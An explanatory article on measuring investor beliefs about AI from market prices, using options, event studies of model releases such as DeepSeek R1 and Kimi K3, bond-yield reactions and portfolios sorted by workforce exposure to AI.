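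Li and Wang suggest that small investors now buy so many puts that the smirk reflects their demand more than informed fear. They had no data on who was trading, so this is a guess. Two other signals still worked: the gap between call and put volatilities near the share price, and a measure of how lopsided volatilities are across strikes. Option prices therefore still contain information about AI-era shares, but an expensive put is now weaker evidence that someone knows of trouble ahead.

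### What traders expect from an earnings report

Options that expire just after an earnings report show how large a move traders expect from it. Suppose an option on Nvidia with five trading days left implies a total volatility of 8.4% over those days, and the share's volatility on a normal day is 2.5%. The total variance is 8.4² = 70.6, and four normal days account for 4 × 2.5² = 25 of it. That leaves 45.6 for the day after the report, which is a volatility of 6.75%. The average move that day, up or down, is about 0.8 times the volatility, or 5.4%.

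Options implied a move of that size before Nvidia's report in August 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Options traders brace for US$280 billion Nvidia swing*. They had implied 6.5% in May, and Nvidia's actual moves had averaged 7.4% over the previous 12 quarters. That average includes some of the 10% to 20% moves from early in the AI boom. A strategist at the trading firm Susquehanna said that over the past two years Nvidia had repeatedly moved less than options implied. Option buyers seem to have overpaid in those two years, as they would if dealers charged for the risk of a jump.

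The lower figure means that traders expected fewer surprises from the report, but it is a poor measure of how uncertain they were about AI. Four reports a year with a volatility of 6.75% each would explain only about 8% of the yearly variance of a share with 48% volatility. The rest comes from other days, when investors react to news such as new AI models, interest rate changes and customers' spending plans.

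### Beyond the last expiry date

Listed options expire within a few years, and the longest-dated ones trade little. Bliss and Panigirtzoglou found too few usable prices beyond two months, and Martin notes that even one-year index options have a narrower range of strikes than shorter-dated ones.

A distant AI boom can affect these options only if investors learn something about it before they expire. Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 in 2036 if AI transforms the economy and $50 if it does not. Investors put the chance of a boom at 20%, and for simplicity they ignore interest and risk, so the share costs $240 today. If they expect no news before 2029, they will expect the share to still cost $240 when the last options expire at the end of 2028. The prices of those options would imply no chance of a boom, even though four fifths of the share's value depends on one.

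Now suppose investors expect to learn by 2028 whether the chance of success is really 40% or zero. The share will then be worth either $430 or $50, and option prices will imply a 50% probability for each. They still won't reflect the $1,000 outcome. Investors' beliefs about 2036 are the same in both cases, and option prices differ only because of when investors expect to find out more.

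## Share prices around AI releases and capability news

Event studies measure how share prices move on days when investors learn something new about AI, such as when a company releases a model. Economists calculate how much of a share's movement the overall market would explain, then subtract that from the actual movement.

### Measuring a reaction

The economist first picks the date of the news, called day 0, and a window around it. The window [−1, +1] covers the trading day before, the day itself and the day after. Earlier, more ordinary days show how the share usually moves with the market. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses roughly the days from 120 to 20 before the news. Borri and colleagues, who sort firms by AI beta around 29 major releases, use the days from 250 to 30 before. A regression on those days gives the share's expected return:

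Expected return = α + β × market return

β is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%, and α is its average daily drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return (CAR):

AR(t) = R(t) − [α + β × R_m(t)]

CAR[a, b] = AR(a) + … + AR(b)

R(t) is the share's return on day t and R_m(t) is the market's. Suppose α is 0.05%, β is 1.5, and the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days.

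| Day | Share | Market | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.70% | −0.30% |
| 0 | +6.0% | +1.0% | +1.55% | +4.45% |
| +1 | +1.0% | +0.2% | +0.35% | +0.65% |
| Total | | | | +4.80% |

The move on day 0 is 2.2 standard deviations from zero. A move that large would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 30. Over three days the standard deviation grows to 2% × √3, or 3.5%, so the total is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance about one time in six. A longer window includes the effects of leaks and slow reactions, but it makes a real effect harder to tell from noise. An analyst who tries several windows and reports only one can often get the answer they want.

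### Belief times stake

Suppose a share will be worth V₁ if AI has a rich outcome and V₀ if it does not, and investors put the probability of the rich outcome at p. Ignoring interest, news that changes p changes the share price P by

Percentage change in price = change in p × (V₁ − V₀) / P

The last term is the stake, the difference in the share's value between the two outcomes, as a multiple of its current price. If news raises the probability of the rich outcome by 2 percentage points and the stake is 2, the share rises 4%. A company with half the stake would rise only 2% on the same news. Inferring a change in belief from a price reaction therefore requires an estimate of the stake. Because p is a risk-neutral probability, the price can also move when investors come to value a dollar in the rich outcome more or less than before.

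If the price doesn't move at all, investors may not believe the news, may not think it matters for this company, or may have expected it. Suppose the probability of the rich outcome would be 22% after a strong new model and 12% after a weak one. If investors are 90% sure that the model will be strong, the probability is already 21% before the release. With a stake of two, a strong model raises the share price by only 2%, while a weak one lowers it by 18%. AI developers release better models every few months, so an ordinary improvement may barely move prices even if investors consider it important.

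The good and bad effects of an AI release on a company's share price can also cancel out. A more efficient model lets each customer do the same work with fewer chips, but it may attract more customers. Nvidia's investors had to weigh these two effects in January 2025.

### Nvidia after DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on computing for the training runs, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and that later analyses cast doubt on the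 company's claims.

Share prices moved little until the following Monday, January 27, when Nvidia fell 17%. The drop was the largest one-day loss of market value for any company in US history (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek*). A three-day window around the release would have excluded it.

Choosing January 27 as day 0 avoids that problem, but an analyst who picks a date because prices moved a lot that day can't then use the size of the move as evidence that the news mattered. Other news may also have affected prices, since the fall came at the start of a busy week of technology earnings (Fortune, 2025). But the pattern of losses points to DeepSeek, because an index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1% while Amazon and Meta, which buy chips, rose slightly.

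The number of chips needed for AI equals the number of tasks people give it times the chips each task requires. If R1's methods cut the chips per task by 90%, the number of tasks has to grow tenfold to keep chip demand the same. Investors who sold Nvidia apparently doubted that it would. But R1's methods could instead raise chip demand, because making a resource cheaper to use can increase total consumption of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

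A 17% fall in Nvidia's share price implies a large change in investors' beliefs about chip demand. Suppose the difference between a share's value without a collapse in demand and its value with one equals the share price before the fall. The risk-neutral probability of a collapse then rose by 17 percentage points. If the difference is half that price, the probability rose by 34 points.

Chip demand grew after R1's release. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The leading US developers' closed models fell from 64% of that traffic to 23%, but their use still grew almost fortyfold. These figures favour the second reading. They can't show how much R1 contributed,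 because OpenRouter itself gained customers and nobody knows how many chips companies would have bought if AI had stayed expensive.

Companies that use AI gained from the same news. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao 2025), a preliminary study of US companies, measured abnormal returns from January 21 to January 28. The 733 companies that had discussed generative AI in earlier earnings calls did 1.2% better than those that had not, a gain of about $200 billion. AI providers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao studied separately, lost 4.6% on average. Investors seem to have expected cheap models to move profit from the companies that produce AI to those that use it, which would lower the producers' capture share.

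Zhao's result survives several checks. The two groups did not differ in the six trading days before the release, so there is no sign that a leak had already moved prices. The gain did not reverse in the following month. Companies that had talked about tariffs, another major topic that January, showed no similar gain. But companies that discuss AI may differ from others in ways that also mattered that week. The gain is also much smaller than Nvidia's loss of about $600 billion.

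Investors have been less keen on companies' own AI plans. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 AI investment announcements by large European companies from 2015 to 2024 and found an average return of −0.176% over three days. The reaction was less negative after ChatGPT's release. Investors can believe AI is useful and still think a particular company is paying too much for it.

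### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI's later release of Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, produced almost the same fall in the main US indexes as R1 but hurt different companies. Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of model performance. Running that index's full set of tests cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far smaller saving than R1 had offered. The table shows Taboga's price changes for both releases, with no expected return subtracted.

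| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that R1 changed beliefs about how many chips AI needs, while Kimi K3 added another good supplier at roughly existing prices. Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax compete directly with Moonshot. Alibaba also develops AI models, but it had much less at stake because a rival model doesn't threaten its cloud and shopping businesses.

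Nvidia's fall in July is weak evidence about Kimi K3's effect on share prices, because chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Those events are unlikely to explain why Zhipu AI's shares fell 35% while a world index of technology shares fell 4.4%.

In both cases, AI became better or cheaper and many AI shares fell. AI share prices are therefore not a reliable measure of whether investors think the technology is advancing.

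### The software sell-off of February 2026

Anthropic's releases in early 2026 lowered the share prices of companies that sell software and information to offices. Its Cowork agent carries out tasks with a user's files, and new plug-ins adapted it to particular professions. One plug-in reviewed contracts and drafted confidentiality agreements. On February 3, shares of three companies that serve lawyers fell: Thomson Reuters by 16%, RELX by more than 14% and Wolters Kluwer by more than 12%, according to London South East.

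Sources give different dates for the release of Anthropic's legal plug-in. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, writes that Anthropic announced it on February 2 and that technology shares lost $285 billion of value in the next 24 hours. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* places the release in the previous week, no later than Friday, January 30. A [−1, +1] window includes the crash of February 3 if day 0 is February 2, but ends the day before the crash if day 0 is January 30.

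Software shares had also been falling for months. BIS (2026), the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, reports that they lost almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, or roughly 0.4% per trading day. If an analyst estimates α during such a slide, part of the decline counts as normal, and the estimated abnormal return on the news is too small. If the analyst instead attributes the whole 30% to the February plug-ins, the estimated effect is much too large.

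Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6 within days of the plug-ins (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*). When the windows around two releases overlap, adding up returns separately for each release counts the shared days twice. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) handles this with a regression that estimates the typical effect of each day before and after a release, and lets one day belong to several releases. This method works across many releases with different gaps between them, but it can't be used to work out how much of a single week's fall in share prices came from the plug-ins and how much from Opus 4.6.

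It is also unclear whether investors were judging companies individually. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) found that most of the software sector's drag on US returns in January and February came from an industry-wide fall, and little from differences between companies. Forecasts of short-term earnings growth for US software companies even rose in February. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the market was wrong because AI agents would use existing software rather than replace it.

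However, rising short-term forecasts don't prove that the fall was a mistake. With an 8% discount rate, the constant-growth formula gives a 20% lower share price if investors cut their long-run growth forecast from 4% to 3%, even if next year's payout stays the same. A large fall can therefore come from a modest change in beliefs about the 2030s, which investors can't test against next year's earnings.

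### The COBOL announcement

Gong's event study, the only formal one of this period, covers a later episode. On February 23, Anthropic said that its Claude Code tool could help modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM computers. IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their largest one-day drop since 2000 (Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026)).

Gong compared eight companies that maintain or modernize old systems, including IBM and Accenture, with 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. Seven large software and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, were the market benchmark. Gong examined windows around a January 27 Anthropic presentation, the COBOL news (which Gong dated to February 24) and a March 5 Anthropic report on jobs. None of these windows includes the February 3 crash.

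Around the January presentation, the service companies had an average CAR of −2.2% over three days. Around the March report, their average was almost zero, while the financial companies' was −3.1%. The service companies lost the most in February, but the February results depend heavily on the window.

| Window around February 24 | Service companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| [0, +1] | −0.92% | +0.26% |
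| [−1, +1] | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| [−3, +3] | −7.63% | −4.80% |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that the service companies lost about 5.5 of their 6.4 points on February 23. Anthropic's announcement and IBM's fall both came that day, so day 0, February 24, is a day late. Gong chose February 24 as the main date partly because it gave the clearest contrast between the groups, which makes the contrast look more certain than it is.

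The financial companies' losses are harder to explain. Cheaper modernization should help a bank that wants to replace an old system, yet their shares lost about 2.9% on February 23. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes other news that reached investors that day. President Trump had announced new tariffs over the weekend after the Supreme Court struck down most of the old ones, and Citrini Research had published its fictional account of an AI-driven crisis. Fear of a financial crisis would hurt banks whether or not they used COBOL. The conflict in the Middle East in early March could similarly have affected the results for the jobs report.

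The statistical test also assumes that the companies' abnormal returns were independent, which they probably weren't, because investors tend to sell similar companies together. The service companies' average of −6.39% is 4.6 standard errors from zero under that assumption. If the returns had a correlation of 0.3 that day, the standard error would be about twice as large, and the average would be only 2.2 standard errors from zero. In a regression that also accounts for how often each company's filings mention old systems, the service companies did 2.6 percentage points worse than the software companies, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

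Accenture and Cognizant, which sell COBOL modernization, fell 6% and 6.6% on February 23, while the S&P 500 fell about 1%. So investors probably expected AI to take work from these companies, but Gong's figures don't give a precise estimate of how much.

### When the benchmark reacts too

Subtracting the market's movement makes sense only if the news did not move the market. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) shows how the benchmark can distort the result in either direction. When Intel announced a delay to its new chips in July 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose. An industry index containing AMD would therefore have raised Intel's expected return and made its abnormal return look too negative. When regulators approved a Biogen drug for Alzheimer's disease in 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug,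 also rose. An index containing Eli Lilly would have understated Biogen's gain from the news.

Gong's benchmark probably hid part of the service companies' loss in the same way. PE Insights' *Software reset prompts recalibration across private equity portfolios* reported that software shares fell sharply on February 23, with Datadog down 11%. Datadog is not one of Gong's seven benchmark companies, but trading in the seven rose almost as much as in the service companies, which suggests that investors were reacting to the same news. For example, if the seven fell 3% that day, the S&P 500 fell 1%, and β was 1 against both, the service companies' abnormal return of −5.5% against the benchmark would be −7.5% against the S&P 500.

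Even a broad index can have this problem when a few AI companies are very large. Suppose the companies in the S&P 500 were worth $50 trillion before DeepSeek's shock. Nvidia's $600 billion loss then lowered the index by 1.2%. The index fell 1.5%, so the other companies fell only about 0.3%. With a β of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14% measured against the whole index but about −16.4% against the index without Nvidia.

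Johannesson and colleagues suggest removing the affected companies from the benchmark, trying several benchmarks, or looking at prices within the day. Minute-by-minute prices help when the news has an exact time, as a company announcement usually does. They would have helped less with R1, whose importance investors worked out over several days.

No choice of share index solves the problem if AI news affects nearly every company. Suppose Anthropic's plug-ins cost software companies $285 billion but saved their customers the same amount. That gain would be less than 0.6% of a $50 trillion stock market, too small to notice on an ordinary day. Anthropic was still private, so its gain would not have appeared in share prices either. And if a release convinced investors that AI would raise every company's profits, the benchmark would rise with them and the average abnormal return would be about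 zero. Event studies of shares are therefore much better at finding companies that AI might hurt than at detecting an economy-wide boom that investors expect.

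## Bond yields around model releases as a check on share prices

Share prices move with both expected profits and the discount rate, while the price of a safe government bond moves only with the discount rate. Comparing the two around AI releases can help separate news about profits from changes in the discount rate.

The simplest case is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment when it matures. If it pays $1 in h years, its price today is the average of M, the stochastic discount factor, across possible futures at that date. Its yield is

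Yield = E[M]^(−1/h) − 1

If E[M] rises by 1% for a dollar due in ten years, the ten-year yield falls by about 0.1 percentage points.

The same fall matters more for a share, because many of its payouts come later. The share in the earlier example, with a $4 payout, an 8% discount rate and 4% growth, is worth $100. If the discount rate falls to 7.9%, the share is worth about $102.60, with no change in expected profits. If the share price instead rises to $105, the other $2.40 has to come from higher expected growth or a lower equity premium. If the price stays at $100 while bond yields fall by 0.1 points, investors must expect growth to be 0.1 points lower or demand an equity premium 0.1 points higher.

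### Thirty release dates

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi examine US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They look at the 15 or 30 trading days on each side of the release. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

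The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks might explain this, since outside experts had early access to some of the models. But windows long enough to include leaks are also noisy. If long-term yields typically move by 0.06 points a day, their total move over the shorter window has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, which would hide a fall of 0.1 points around any single release. Averaging 30 releases whose windows didn't overlap would cut the noise to about 0.06 points, or 0.085 points with the longer window. The study has less independent evidence than that, because 16 of its 30 dates fall in 2025 and their windows overlap.

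### Tests for a small sample

Standard significance formulas can mislead with so few events, so Andrews and Farboodi use tests designed for small samples. Their permutation test replaces the real release dates with random ones, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If few sets of random dates produce as large a fall as the real dates, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that a release was equally likely on any trading day of the year, which would be wrong if one company's release prompts rivals to hurry theirs.

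The time-shift test doesn't need this assumption, but it does assume that yield changes behave the same way throughout the period. It keeps the release dates and their spacing, and slides the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out every model released after July 7, 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them. They look at how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. It moved earlier around 17 releases, which they count as good news about AI progress, and later around 13. The table gives p-values corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least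 as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the evidence is modest. The correction doesn't allow for trying two windows. Doubling the smaller p-value is a simple way to do so, and gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence is clearer for the good-news releases, where the doubled p-values are 0.014 and 0.06.

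Yields also fell more when the forecast moved further towards an early date. For ten-year inflation-protected bonds, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61 with 15-day windows. Across all the bonds, the corrected p-value for this link was 0.003 with 15-day windows but 0.441 with 30-day windows.

If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the bad-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were also good news, only less good than the others. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 bad-news releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, though, because the forecast has stayed above 95% since then.

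Other news could still have caused part of the fall in yields. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when frightened investors were buying safe bonds. Leaving out any one date barely changes the size of the good-news effect, but leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant.

### How the study changed

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 and included DeepSeek among its companies. It found an average fall of more than 0.12 points and concluded that new models may have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. The 2026 version concludes only that investors may take transformative AI seriously, and leaves open whether they expect it to raise or lower growth.

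Some of the dates changed too. The 2025 list uses the full release of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, while the 2026 list uses the preview release that September. Both choices are reasonable, but the windows are three months apart, so they cover different news.

In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi also reported that yields fell more consistently than usual around releases but did not move by larger amounts. They had expected larger moves in both directions, because investors who learn a lot about AI should react strongly. This is a reason to doubt that bond investors learned very much from the releases.

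### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In Cochrane's basic model, faster expected growth raises interest rates. If a single typical investor prices all bonds, falling yields therefore suggest that investors expect consumption to grow more slowly than they did before. Falling yields could also mean that investors see a lower chance of an extreme outcome that would make bonds worthless to their owners, such as human extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters.

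Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with a risk-aversion coefficient of two, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of both. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower yields, because people save more as a precaution. That effect compounds over time, so it should lower interest rates more for distant years than for nearer ones, but bond yields show no clear sign of this.

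These changes in belief look too large when added up. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. The second is possible only if investors started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about 26% per decade. Ordinary long-term bonds also gained value relative to inflation-protected ones. A lower chance of extinction would have raised both prices in the same proportion, so it can't be the only cause of the price changes.

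Yields can also fall while investors expect faster growth, if they expect the gains to go to few people. The households that set bond prices may fear for their wages and own little of the AI industry. If a release lowers the consumption they expect in ten years by 0.5%, the ten-year yield falls by 0.1 percentage points, again with a risk-aversion coefficient of two. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a much more extreme case from a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%.

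Yields can fall without anyone becoming poorer if the gains go to wealthy owners who save much of them, as in Caballero's model. PIMCO, a large bond investor, adds that narrowly shared gains and an uncertain transition may lead people to save more as a precaution.

Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), argue that good news about AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, which leaves more money to repay bondholders. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. They find that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 model releases. A rough conversion from their estimates suggests that investors would have to raise their growth forecast by about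 0.013 points per release to explain that fall. This is a smaller and more believable change than the 0.049-point cut in the standard model. However, the article's notes put the effect on yields at 1.01 points instead of 0.7.

The fiscal explanation also depends on taxes. Congress could use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. If AI moves income from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes less, the average tax rate can fall even as total income rises, according to Brookings Institution research reported by Fortune (2026).

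Two findings by Andrews and Farboodi count against safer government debt as the main cause. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around releases. The gap between corporate and government yields also didn't widen around good news, though it should have if only government debt had become safer. Neither finding is decisive, because default insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation, one of the risks that Lustig, Kung and Paron expect faster growth to reduce, and good news about AI may have made corporate debt safer too.

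None of these explanations means that AI has lowered yields overall. Long-term Treasury yields had reached multiyear highs by September 2026, and MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that some people blame borrowing by AI companies for part of the rise.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the releases in these studies were closed models, whose owners don't share the trained weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by the Columbia University economist Daniel Björkegren, also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025.

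Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The p-value for the difference is below 0.01. Across all 47 releases, the effect is close to zero. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

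Open and closed models use similar technology, so beliefs about technical progress alone can't easily explain why bond yields react to their releases in opposite ways. Investors may instead care about who profits. If closed models concentrate the gains among a few wealthy owners, saving rises and yields fall. Open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may need to borrow, which pushes yields up. The opposite reactions fit the explanations based on inequality better than the one based on government debt, since either type of model could raise growth and tax revenue.

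But releases of open and closed models often came close together. Anthropic released Claude 2, a closed model, on July 11, 2023, and Meta released Llama 2, an open one, a week later. The 31-day windows around these releases share 26 trading days. The regression can separate the effects of open and closed releases only by assuming that each type has a typical effect and that the effects add together.

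Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The contrast between good and bad news is therefore less certain than its p-values suggest.

### Share reactions alongside bond yields

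The bond results are most useful for ruling out interest rates as the explanation for large share-price moves. Nvidia's shares fell 17% after DeepSeek R1. For a share with the 8% discount rate and 4% growth used above, the discount rate would have to rise by about 0.8 percentage points in a day to cause a fall that large. That is several times the average change in yields around releases, so investors must have changed their minds about Nvidia's profits or its particular risks.

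Smaller moves across the whole market are harder to interpret. If yields fall by 0.1 percentage points around a release, a 2% or 3% rise in share prices could come entirely from the lower discount rate rather than from higher expected profits.

Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around good-news releases. Falling yields should have raised both if nothing else changed, so investors may also have lowered their profit forecasts or demanded a higher equity premium. But the test could easily have missed a rise of 2.6%. If the S&P 500 has a yearly volatility of 16%, its average return over 17 separate 60-day windows has a standard error of about 1.9%. For Nvidia, with a volatility of 48%, it is about 5.7%.

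Bond yields also can't show what happened to the equity premium, and the right correction to a share's return depends on why yields fell. The discount rate for shares probably falls along with bond yields if investors expect slower consumption growth, but it may not change if only government debt became safer. In Maresca's model, the premium rises by much more than the safe rate can fall, so investors discount future profits more heavily. A share that held its price would then be a sign of higher expected profits, even though the simple comparison with bonds would suggest lower ones.

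## Firms sorted by how much of their work AI could do

Economists sort companies by AI exposure and compare their returns to learn which ones investors expect to gain from AI, something bond yields can't show. One measure of exposure is based on the work a company's employees do. If investors expect AI to take over office work, AI news should move an insurer's shares more than a mining company's.

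The idea predates ChatGPT. Zhang (2019) found that companies with many workers in routine jobs that machines could do earn lower stock returns on average. These companies can automate when business is bad, which makes their shares safer. Generative AI changed which jobs count as replaceable, since it is best at non-routine mental work, which tends to be well paid.

### From tasks to companies

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, built a measure of exposure for this newer kind of AI. They started with O*NET, a US database that describes each occupation by its tasks, about 22 on average. They gave all 19,265 task descriptions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and asked whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. The model put each task into one of four groups:

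- AI can't help enough, for example because the task is physical.
- AI can already halve the time through an ordinary chat window.
- AI could do so once someone builds software around it, such as a link to the company's own records.
- AI could do so only if it could also process images.

In a later version of the study, 14% of tasks were directly exposed and another 22% indirectly, according to *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

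The next step is to work out what share of each occupation's tasks is exposed. Eisfeldt and colleagues then used millions of public employee profiles, collected by the data company Revelio Labs from sites such as LinkedIn, to estimate how many people each listed company employs in each occupation. In its simplest form, the calculation is

Company's exposure = Σ (share of workers in an occupation × exposed share of that occupation's tasks)

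Suppose 70% of a company's workers are accountants, with 60% of their tasks exposed to AI, and 30% are drivers, with 5% of their tasks exposed. The company's exposure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%.

As a check, Eisfeldt and colleagues looked at earnings calls from 2023. Managers of more exposed companies talked more about generative AI, even outside the information technology industries. But the score measures what AI could do, which may differ a lot from what a company will use it for. It also depends on a 2023 model's estimates of what was possible, and online profiles probably miss many manual workers.

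### Long-short portfolios and known return factors

Economists usually rank companies by exposure and divide them into five equal groups. A long-short portfolio buys the most exposed fifth and sells short the least exposed fifth, so its return is the first group's return minus the second's. If the first group rises 3% and the second 1%, the portfolio earns 2%. If bad economic news lowers both groups' returns by ten percentage points, the portfolio still earns 2%.

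Other differences between the groups don't cancel. The more exposed companies in this study owned fewer physical assets and had higher market values relative to the assets they did own. Shares like these often rise together when interest rates fall, whatever happens in AI. Economists therefore run a regression on factors, which are the returns of well-known long-short portfolios:

Long-short return = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × value + … + error

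The size factor is the return of small companies minus that of large ones. The value factor is the return of companies whose stock is cheap relative to their accounting value minus that of companies whose stock is expensive. Other common factors are based on profitability, investment and momentum, which is the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. Each b measures how strongly the portfolio moves with a factor, and α is the part of the return that the factors don't explain.

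Suppose an AI portfolio gains 5% in two weeks while the value factor loses 3%. If the portfolio's b for value is −0.5 and the other factors don't move, 1.5 percentage points of the gain came from a general rise in expensive shares, and α is the remaining 3.5%. The adjustment can be much smaller. In Borri and colleagues' study of AI betas, it lowered the weekly return gap between the most and least exposed shares from 0.60% to about 0.53%.

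### The two weeks after ChatGPT

Eisfeldt and colleagues' long-short portfolio, "Artificial Minus Human", earned 5% in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, according to the revised version of their paper. The March 2024 draft, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), reports a return of 0.44% a day, which compounds to 5% over eleven trading days.

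The 2023 version used daily returns of US listed companies from November 15, 2022 to March 31, 2023. In that version, the gap kept widening after the first two weeks and passed 9% by the end of March.

Exposed companies also did better than others in the same industry, by about 0.4% a day. The difference was clear in finance and manufacturing but small in mining and construction, where AI could do few of the tasks. In real estate and rental, exposed companies did significantly worse.

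The revised paper finds that the workforce effect is distinct from product exposure, meaning the gain to companies that sell AI or things AI needs, such as cloud computing. The workforce effect was stronger in companies with more data of their own. This fits the task scores, because many tasks become exposed only when AI can use a company's records.

The 5% comes from a single event, so it is less certain than one might expect from the large number of companies. If the portfolio's return has a standard deviation of 0.5% on an ordinary day, 5% over eleven days is three standard deviations from zero. If the daily standard deviation is 0.8%, 5% is only 1.9 standard deviations from zero. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the Federal Reserve also signalled smaller interest rate rises, which helped the kind of shares that exposed companies tend to have. Comparing companies within industries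 removes some of this effect, but probably not all. Extending the window to March brings in more unrelated news, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

### How much automation a 5% gain implies

A small saving on wages from automation could explain the gain. Suppose a company has yearly revenue of $100 million, pays $40 million in wages and $50 million in other costs, and earns $10 million in profit. At 20 times profit, it is worth $200 million. A 5% gain adds $10 million to its value, which requires $0.5 million of extra profit a year, or 1.25% of the wage bill. If AI could do 30 percentage points more of this company's work than of an unexposed company's, the company would need to save only about 4% of the wages for that extra share of work.

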